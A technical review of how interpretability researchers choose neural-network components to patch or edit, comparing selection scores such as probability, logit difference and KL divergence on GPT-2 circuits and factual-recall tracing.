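# Choosing Which Parts of a Neural Network to Patch or Edit by a Single Score

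## How researchers pick components with a single score

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by what happens in its internal parts. Its main tool is intervention, in which researchers overwrite, remove or add to what one part computes and observe how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes the practical side of this work as a pipeline in which researchers first locate the parts responsible for a behaviour and then manipulate them to change it.

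Researchers have to search for the components they want to patch or edit. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use because of its modest size, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections in it. Because that is too many to inspect by hand, researchers usually compute one number, the selection score, for every candidate component, sort the list and intervene on those at the top. When the position in the text also matters, each candidate is a site, meaning a component together with a token position.

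### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At every token position this vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from the name of a landmark to the last word of the sentence. MLP blocks (also called feed-forward layers) work on one position at a time, through neurons that each respond to some pattern in the stream and add a fixed vector in proportion. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the stream after layer l is

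h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a is the attention contribution and m the MLP contribution. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw number z for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: P(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(w), with the sum over all tokens w. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers also work with features. These are directions in a model's activations that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts.

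### Activation patching, step by step

An activation is the output of a component on a particular input. Activation patching scores a component by moving its activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". This is the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", changes only the landmark and leads to "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

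1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations of all components of interest.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but at one site put in the stored activation from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.

If "Paris" scores higher in the patched run than in the corrupted run, the activation at that site carries information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. The patching effect is the increase in score. Repeating the third step at every site gives a map of the model with one number per site.

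A large number on this map shows where the information passes, not necessarily where the model computed it. The stored activation of a component in layer 20 depends on what the 19 layers before it computed on the clean prompt. Restoring that activation can therefore bring back "Paris" even if the decisive computation happened much earlier.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that which components the map can show depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted one is "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that establish that the answer must be a country behave similarly on both prompts, so their patching effect is near zero, however necessary they are. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation would reveal the components that register the language, but not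 those that identify the landmark.

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of swapping in a second landmark. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. They called this form of activation patching causal tracing. With noise, the researcher doesn't need to find a matching prompt of equal length. But noise doesn't provide a natural wrong answer to compare with "Paris", so Zhang and Nanda had to reuse the one from the token swap when they wanted that comparison.

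Researchers can also place a corrupted activation into the clean run. Ablation is similar, but it sets the component's contribution to zero, to its average over many inputs or to its value on another input. Restoring behaviour tests whether an activation is sufficient, while breaking it tests whether the activation is necessary, so the two tests can select different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third, C. If C requires both inputs, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it. The second arrangement also occurs in real models. For example, some attention heads in GPT-2 small are inactive until a researcher ablates another head, and then partly replace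 its function.

Exact patching requires one run of the model per site and per prompt pair, which takes a lot of compute for tens of thousands of connections. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes with small changes in the activation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that this shortcut adds noise. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean when measured exactly, but often exceeded the mean when estimated from gradients.

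### Four scores for the same patch

Researchers commonly use four formulas to measure whether the patched run "does better". An invented example lets us compare them on the same patch. The vocabulary has only three tokens, Paris, Rome and London. Their logits are 5, 1 and 1 in the clean run and 1, 5 and 1 in the corrupted run. The patch raises the logit of Paris from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else. LD is the logit difference z(Paris) − z(Rome), and D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)] is the KL divergence of the output distribution Q from the distribution P.

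| Selection score | Patching effect | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(Paris) patched − P(Paris) corrupted | 0.1173 − 0.0177 = 0.0996 |
| Log-probability | log P(Paris) patched − log P(Paris) corrupted | −2.143 + 4.036 = 1.893 |
| Logit difference, raw | LD patched − LD corrupted | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Logit difference, normalised | (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) | 2 / 8 = 0.25 |
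| KL divergence | D(clean‖corrupted) − D(clean‖patched) | 3.788 − 1.966 = 1.822 |

The normalised logit difference usually lies between 0, when a patch has no effect, and 1, when it fully restores the clean result. Probabilities can be normalised in the same way.

Probability and log-probability measure only the correct token, while the logit difference compares it with a wrong one. The logit difference equals log P(Paris) − log P(Rome), because the sum in the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. A component that raises the logits of all cities equally therefore leaves it unchanged. The logit difference also rises when a patch only makes the wrong answer less likely. A patch that damaged the model until all three logits were equal would score 0.5 on the normalised scale, twice the value of the patch in the table. KL divergence measures changes across the whole vocabulary, including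 those unrelated to landmarks. These differences are enough to make the scores rank components differently. Some researchers use accuracy instead, and the patch in the table would score zero on it because Rome still has the highest logit.

KL divergence doesn't work in attribution patching when the estimate starts from the unaltered model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum. The gradient at a minimum is also zero, so every connection gets a score of zero.

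### From scores to a choice

Researchers average the score over many prompt pairs, then apply a rule to choose which components to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the top k. Edge attribution patching, the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, sorts the connections by absolute score and keeps the k highest. The experiments in *Weight Patching* (2026) use the top 20 attention heads and the top 200 neurons. This rule always returns k components, regardless of how many the behaviour depends on.

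With a cut-off, the number of selected components can vary. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its patching effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. Researchers using this rule don't have to judge plots by eye, but whether a head passes depends on the other heads' scores. If the effects of 144 heads were just normally distributed noise, about seven would still pass. A single head with a very large effect also increases the standard deviation, which can cause moderately important heads to fail the test.

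With either rule, researchers must decide whether to rank components by signed value or by magnitude. Some components lower the score of the correct answer, and ranking by signed value puts them at the bottom. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) ranks connections by magnitude, on the grounds that harmful components are part of what the model does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, treat the two options as serving different goals. Researchers can keep only the positive effects if they want to know what supports a behaviour, but they also need the negative ones if they want the model's full procedure.

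Selecting the top k components, or all those above a cut-off, ignores how components act together. Two heads that can substitute for each other may each show no effect when ablated alone, even though ablating both would destroy the behaviour. Scoring every possible set of heads would account for this, but there are too many sets. Pythia-410M, an open model, has 384 heads (24 layers of 16) and about 10^16 possible sets of eight.

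Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use greedy search as a compromise in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They add one head at a time and test each candidate jointly with those already chosen, so a head's value can change as the set grows. Choosing eight heads this way from all 384 would take 3,044 evaluations, and they reduce this number further by shortlisting heads first. The method can still miss the two interchangeable heads, because neither looks worth adding at the first step.

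*Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses "greedy" for a procedure that needs less computation. It starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the part already built. The result is a connected circuit, a subset of components and connections that should account for the behaviour, but the scores stay fixed throughout and the procedure does not measure interactions. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) replaces the step-by-step choice with an integer linear program, an optimisation method that finds the best-scoring valid circuit of a given size. This method chooses all the connections together, but it still relies on one fixed score for each.

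Researchers then check a finished circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)],

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with all components ablated. The check thus depends on a score as well. Mueller and colleagues concede that no choice of m is perfect and write that "the metric defines the task".

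### When the goal is to change the model

Patching changes the model's behaviour only during the current run. A weight edit changes the model's stored parameters, so the new behaviour appears in every later run. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, replaces a single fact by altering one matrix in one MLP block. For example, it can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations for as long as the changed behaviour should last.

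The score used to choose where to make such a change often measures something other than the effect of the change. Causal tracing measures how much a clean activation restores the true answer after noise has corrupted the subject. Editing aims to produce a new, usually false answer to an intact prompt and its paraphrases, without changing answers about similar subjects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) concludes that causal tracing "answers a different question than model editing does". A layer can carry a fact without being the best place to overwrite it, because other layers may be able to override what it contributes.

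### Four meanings of a robust choice

Researchers who call a choice of components robust may have tested any of four things, and passing one test guarantees little about the others.

The test that takes the least compute is to change only the formula for the selection score, keeping the prompts, activations and components the same. The researcher then compares the two rankings, or measures the overlap between the two selected sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores for every patch, because running the model takes most of the compute, and they treat agreement between scores as stronger evidence than any single score. Where the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

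Researchers can check whether they would choose the same components using another corruption or another kind of ablation. Disagreement here is harder to interpret, because changing the corrupted prompt can change which information is traced, and both maps may be correct. Even a smaller change can matter. When Méloux and colleagues varied only the strength of the noise added to GPT-2 small's prompts, the set of important connections shifted. A circuit found at one noise level is therefore evidence about disturbances of roughly that size.

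One statistical test of a circuit's stability is to rebuild it from another sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn from the original prompts with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the mean Jaccard index was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means that they share about 72 of every 100 connections. The index was 0.790 with new prompts from the same source and 0.799 with paraphrases. The bootstrap figure probably overstates the instability for anyone with a large supply of prompts, because each resample omits about 37% of the originals on average. But it is well below 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose for calling a circuit stable.

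Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new wording. A better estimation method substantially reduced the effect of new prompts. They attribute the effect of new wording to the model itself, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, adding more prompts with the old wording will not reduce that effect.

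Mahale divides the analyst's choices more finely, into discovery objective, ablation, corruption, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. Most of these belong to one of the tests above. Changing the selection rule, such as the size threshold, can change the outcome even when every score stays the same.

A ranking can be identical under every score, corruption and sample of prompts and still point to a poor place for an edit. Hase and colleagues note that many studies validated their choice of site by intervening there and finding that the intervention worked. This test is not enough, because the same change might have worked elsewhere. To find out, researchers need to try the same intervention at sites that the score ranked low.

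## Attention heads in GPT-2 small: probability, logit difference and KL divergence compared

The effect of changing only the selection score's formula is hard to judge without knowing which components matter. Zhang and Nanda tested it on a task for which other researchers had already traced the responsible attention heads by hand.

### The indirect object task

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together carry out roughly this procedure.

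They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only where it feeds into one chosen destination, such as the logits or another head. This separates a head's direct influence on that destination from influence that passes through other heads. They also examined which earlier words each head attends to, meaning which words it takes information from. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero. Half of the 26 heads belong to the five classes that Zhang and Nanda later looked for:

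- Duplicate Token heads (0.1 and 3.0) are active at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before.
- Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) register the same repetition by a different route.
- S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they turn the Name Movers' attention away from John.
- Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
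- Negative Name Mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, which hurts the answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the model's losses when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

The other 13 are two heads whose output the Induction heads use, three weaker variants of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and eight backup heads that take over when other heads are ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

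Even for the intact model, how well it appears to perform depends on the score. Over 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference between Mary and John was 3.56, and Mary was more likely than John 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of Mary was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John, so most of the remaining probability must go to words that are neither name. Accuracy falls between these two percentages, with GPT-2 small getting 79.7% of such prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

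Probability can also change without much change in logit difference. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about John to the prompts, the probability of the correct name rose from 0.49 to 0.59, while the logit difference hardly changed (3.55 to 3.64). The added sentence apparently made the model more likely to continue with a name, but not much better at picking the right one.

### Three scores and two corruptions

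Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts from the same templates. They corrupted the second "John" in each prompt, either by replacing it with "Mary", which makes John the correct answer, or by adding noise to its token vector. They then restored the clean output of each head in turn, at all token positions, and applied their cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows how many heads of each class they detected.

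| Corruption | Score | Name Mover | Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition | Negative Name Mover | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Name swap | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
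| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Every head that passed the cut-off is among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, so no irrelevant head passed under any of the scores. The misses are more serious, since heads 0.1, 6.9, 7.3, 9.6 and 10.0 did not pass under any combination, and two of them are Name Movers, which write the answer. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit also takes path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

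With the name swap, the choice of score makes little difference. Logit difference and KL divergence select the same seven heads, and probability selects six of them. With noise, logit difference selects eight heads, probability seven and KL divergence six, and only five heads appear in all three sets. The selection made by logit difference also depends least on the corruption. The Jaccard index between the name-swap set and the noise set is 0.88 for logit difference, 0.63 for KL divergence and 0.44 for probability.

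Noise also wrongly made head 0.10 appear to harm the answer under probability and KL divergence. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. (The table leaves it out because it is one of the weaker variants.) Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly.

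Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a name swap, they behave normally and attend to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' output after noise recovers only about half of the clean logit difference (0.49 on the normalised scale), whereas restoring it after a name swap recovers all of it (1.04). They call this evidence tentative, but it is a reason to trust the name-swap rows of the table more than the noise rows.

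### Why probability misses head 11.10

The only disagreement in the name-swap rows is over head 11.10, a Negative Name Mover. After the swap, the model gives Mary an average probability of only 0.03. Patching can't lower this below zero, so no patching effect can be below −0.03. The lower cut-off is two standard deviations below the mean effect over all heads, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. A harmful head therefore reaches the cut-off only if patching it removes at least nine tenths of Mary's remaining probability. Patching head 10.7 did so, but patching head 11.10 removed almost three quarters, an effect of −0.022, and fell short.

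The cut-off partly explains why probability missed head 11.10, which is about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. A researcher who looked at the ranked list would probably have noticed it. But a looser cut-off would not help when the corruption is stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones ("Alice and Bob … Carol"), as Wang and colleagues had done, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, which leaves practically no room for a negative effect. Probability missed both harmful heads, but logit difference still found them.

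The problem is smaller under noise, because Mary keeps a probability of 0.13, which leaves more room for a harmful head to lower it. If a researcher instead patches a corrupted activation of head 11.10 into the clean run, the harm goes away and Mary's probability can rise from about 0.48 towards 1. The floor problem therefore comes from combining probability with clean-to-corrupted patching, the only direction that Zhang and Nanda tested.

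Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite distortion. Zhang and Nanda also tried a score from earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, a larger open model. This score divides the gain in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. That probability was usually tiny, so the division magnified the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

### A worked example with three heads

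An invented case with only three tokens, Mary, John and "other", helps trace the disagreement through the formulas. "Other" stands for every word except the two names. In the corrupted run, the logits for the three tokens are 0, 1 and 4, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. In the clean run, the logits are 5, 1 and 4, and the probabilities are 0.721, 0.013 and 0.265.

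Suppose that patching head A raises the logits of both names by 3, patching head B raises Mary's logit by 1 and lowers John's by 1, and patching head C lowers Mary's logit by 2. The patching effects are as follows.

| Head | Logits after patch | Probability | Log-probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 4) | +0.138 | +2.20 | 0 | +1.41 |
| B | (1, 0, 4) | +0.029 | +1.00 | +2 | +0.71 |
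| C | (−2, 1, 4) | −0.015 | −1.99 | −2 | −1.43 |

The KL effect simplifies to the average change in the logits, weighted by the clean probabilities, minus the change in the logarithm of the softmax sum. For head A this gives 0.721 × 3 + 0.013 × 3 − ln(129.28 / 58.32) = 2.20 − 0.80, or 1.41 if the two terms are left unrounded. For head B the names exchange logits, so the softmax sum stays the same and the effect is 0.721 − 0.013 = 0.71.

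Head A ranks far ahead by probability, which is the right measure for finding the head that makes the model most likely to write "Mary". But head A also makes "John" more likely. It raises the probability of a name without favoring the correct one, and after the patch "John" has a probability of 0.42 and "Mary" only 0.16.

Logit difference measures only the choice between John and Mary, so it gives head A a score of zero and heads B and C equal and opposite scores. Zhang and Nanda use a head like A to argue for logit difference. They say a head that raises the logits of all names may be important but doesn't belong in the circuit for this task. That is true if the task is only to choose between the two names. But leaving the head out could be a mistake for someone trying to raise the model's 79.7% accuracy, because the model almost never prefers the wrong name, and many of its errors are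 probably other words.

KL divergence correctly shows that heads A and B bring the whole output closer to the clean run and that head C takes it further away. Head C ranks first by magnitude, just ahead of A. Head A does well even though it gives John a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.013 in the clean run. KL divergence weights each token by its clean probability, so an excess on an unlikely token adds little to the divergence by itself, and the increase in Mary's probability matters more.

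Head C is again limited by the fact that probability can't fall below zero. If it took 20 from Mary's logit instead of 2, its effect on probability would only go from −0.015 to −0.017. If Mary's corrupted logit had been 4 instead of 0, subtracting the same 2 would have lowered Mary's probability by 0.374, about 25 times as much. Log-probability has no such floor, but it still ranks head A first because, like probability, it measures only how likely Mary is.

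### Which name to change

Zhang and Nanda missed most of the Name Movers because of the word they corrupted. In a further experiment, they kept the second "John" and replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". They also ran a version that added noise to the same two words.

| Corruption of first subject and object | Score | Helpful heads detected | Harmful heads detected |
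|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| Random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Five of the six combinations now find all three Name Movers, and none finds any S-Inhibition heads. Both results fit what the heads do. With random names, the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so a patch can restore the name only if the stored activation itself contains it. The Name Movers' output contains the name, but the S-Inhibition heads only direct attention within the sentence, and "Mary" is no longer there.

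When the corruption changes only the second "John", both names are still in the sentence, but the model predicts the wrong one. Restoring one S-Inhibition head can then redirect several Name Movers at once, while restoring one Name Mover corrects only that head's contribution. To measure how much depends on this redirection, Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of all four S-Inhibition heads with output that marked Mary as the repeated name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, nearly a complete reversal.

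The choice of replacement names thus matters more here than the choice of score. Under logit difference, the heads selected after the two kinds of name replacement have a Jaccard index of 0.33. The lowest index between two scores in the first experiment was 0.56, for logit difference and KL divergence under noise. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploration, because they narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, which here means changing all the names.

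The second table also weakens the case for KL divergence, which misses both harmful heads even though it has no floor. Zhang and Nanda don't explain why. The cut-off may be the reason, because three large positive effects increase the standard deviation and make it harder for a moderate negative effect to pass. Logit difference was the only score that detected both harmful heads in all of these experiments.

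### The case for logit difference, and for computing several scores

Heimersheim and Nanda argue for logit difference because each component of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of that stream, apart from a rescaling step before the output. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to the probability. In their example, a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference, regardless of what the other components do. Increasing a logit by 2, however, may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

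The choice of metric matters when patching GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a sudden jump in probability. Log-probability levels off after the same layer because, once Paris is the top answer, log-probability can barely rise further, even if the model keeps becoming more confident. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where Paris overtakes its last competitors, and is insensitive to everything else. A researcher who saw only the probability or rank plot might conclude that one or two layers are responsible for the whole effect.

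Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately, because the logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. Another option is to use only the correct answer's logit, but this can't distinguish a component that helps that answer specifically from one that raises many logits.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing scores in one table, with a row for every patch and a column for each score, including at least one score that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. Some columns can measure things other than the output. For example, a researcher who wants to find out what controls a Name Mover can measure how much it attends to Mary. They think the choice of score matters less for confirming a circuit, where all scores should agree. They accept accuracy for that purpose because researchers ultimately care about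 whether the model gets the answer right.

Zhang and Nanda's results on two other tasks support the use of several scores. In one, GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. When 45 was replaced with 01, logit difference detected five heads. Probability detected three of them and KL divergence detected four, but KL divergence also detected a harmful head, 10.7, that logit difference missed. When noise was used instead, head 6.1 was harmful according to logit difference but helpful according to the other two scores.

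The other task was completing the documentation of a Python function, tested on a small model with four layers. Two heads in the last layer, 3.0 and 3.6, passed under every score and both corruptions, and they usually had the largest effects. Earlier work had found that these two heads move the answer into place. Whether heads with smaller effects passed depended on the score. In this case, the components that the scores agreed on were also the ones with the best independent support.

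### What researchers have done with newer models

Logit difference has since become the usual choice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes its normalised form as standard. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses logit difference to select heads in models that process images and text, citing Zhang and Nanda's recommendation without testing whether it holds for those models.

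Some researchers guard against patches that damage the model's output. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patches in all 36 layers of the open model Qwen3-4B, over 160 prompt pairs. Along with the logit difference, it reports the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers, the separate check that Heimersheim and Nanda ask for. *Test, then Route* (2026), where the model has to answer A or B, counts a patch as changing the answer only if the two letters keep a combined probability of at least 0.30, which excludes patches that badly damage the output. It also reports how far the patch moves the logit difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) pairs a margin score with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2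 (about 0.693).

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) still ranks heads by probability. For Llama 3 8B and three other model families, it uses the mean increase in the probability of the correct or original answer, and lists the change in that answer's logit alongside. The goal was to find heads that restore an answer the model had been persuaded to abandon. Probability's floor at zero does little harm in a search for such helpful heads, but it would make the same ranking a poor way to find heads that work against the answer.

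*Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the probability difference, P(Mary) − P(John) in this task, for cases where logits might mislead. It always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. But it lacks the main advantage of logit difference, which stays the same when both logits rise equally. In the three-head example, head A would score −0.24, because John gains more probability than Mary when both logits rise by 3. Head A would therefore look like the most harmful of the three, even though it doesn't influence the choice between the names.

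Direct comparisons of scores on recent models are less common. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models separate living from non-living things, tried three scores: the average logit difference between two sets of words, the same difference for only the highest-scoring words, and a difference in probability. It chose the full logit difference because it was stable across models, whereas the probability scores compressed the values into a narrow range. The study compared how well each score separated clean from corrupted prompts, but didn't test whether the scores would have selected different components. *Weight Patching* does compare the maps of components that different scores produce in Llama-3.1-8B and finds them nearly identical, but its scores are KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal vectors.

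Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, came close to comparing scores on individual heads. They studied how an assigned identity, such as "good student" or "bad student", changes the answers of small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models to multiple-choice questions. They evaluated whole layers with two scores. One was the rise in the correct answer's logit minus the average rise over all four options, and the other was the share of questions on which the correct option ranked first. But they used only the logit score to pick out twelve individual heads in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, eight helpful and four harmful. Ranking the same heads by the second score would have shown how many of the twelve depend on the choice of score.

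## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: how the score and the corruption move the peak

Researchers could check the heads selected for the indirect object task against a circuit that others had traced by hand, but they have no such reference for factual recall. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts, and later used the result to choose a layer to edit. Other researchers have tested this result by changing the score, the corruption or the number of layers restored at once.

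### The original map

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their selection score was the probability of the true answer. This probability averaged 27.0% on intact prompts and 8.5% after they added noise to the subject's tokens, so fully restoring it would add about 18.6 percentage points.

They first restored the whole residual stream at one token and one layer. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its output from there. The new finding was that restoring it at the last token of the subject also had a strong effect, which peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15. At that token the model has processed "Space Needle" but not yet the words indicating that the answer is a location.

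They then tested the MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring the output of a single block did almost nothing, so they restored ten adjacent layers together. At the last subject token, the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Another experiment tested whether the effect of restoring a clean state depends on the later MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues restored a clean residual stream at the subject token but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. The information in the low layers therefore has to pass through the middle MLP blocks before it can help the model recall the fact. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

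From this they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They did not think any single middle layer had a special role.

They also varied the corruption. The pattern remained when they used uniform noise, noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, or noise on one more token after the subject. But the effects were smaller with uniform and matched noise, and much weaker noise hardly damaged the answer, which left little to restore. None of these tests replaced the subject with another real subject.

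### Swapping the subject flattens the peak

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts for that purpose. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 above that of the other prompt's answer.

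Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Both corruptions also gave large effects in the first three layers, which Zhang and Nanda set aside because GPT-2's first MLP block strongly affects its output on any task. The smaller GPT-2 large showed the same contrast.

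Part of the difference may arise because a swap gives the model a coherent subject and a confident answer, Kyoto, which a few restored MLP outputs must overturn, whereas after noise they only have to supply a missing answer. The normalised logit difference also has a different scale in the two cases. Each pair runs in both directions, so a swap moves the average logit difference from 6.85 to −6.85, a distance of 13.7. If noise leaves it near zero, the distance is only about half as large and the same gain in logits gives twice the score, which could explain a twofold difference but not a fivefold one.

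Noise can also give the flatter peak. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, each preceded by two solved examples. They corrupted the two numbers in the last problem and restored single MLP layers at the final token. For addition and subtraction, swapping in other numbers made the peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. So a researcher can't correct for noise by discounting every peak by a fixed amount.

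### Which subject token matters depends on the score

The score has less effect on the peak's layer than on its token position. Zhang and Nanda extended the experiment to every token and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens (those between the first and the last).

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
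|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A researcher who scores by probability and corrupts by swapping subjects would conclude that the last token matters most, while one who uses logit difference and noise would conclude that the middle tokens matter more. Probability also gave more weight to the last token with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

Zhang and Nanda don't explain the gap, but softmax probably contributes to it. When the correct answer starts out unlikely, probability makes the strongest site's lead look larger than logit difference does. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one starts 4 logits behind, with a probability of 0.018. A patch that raises its logit by 1 adds 0.029 to the probability, and a patch that raises it by 3 adds 0.251. The second patch's effect is 3 times as large as the first's by logit difference and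 8.5 times as large by probability.

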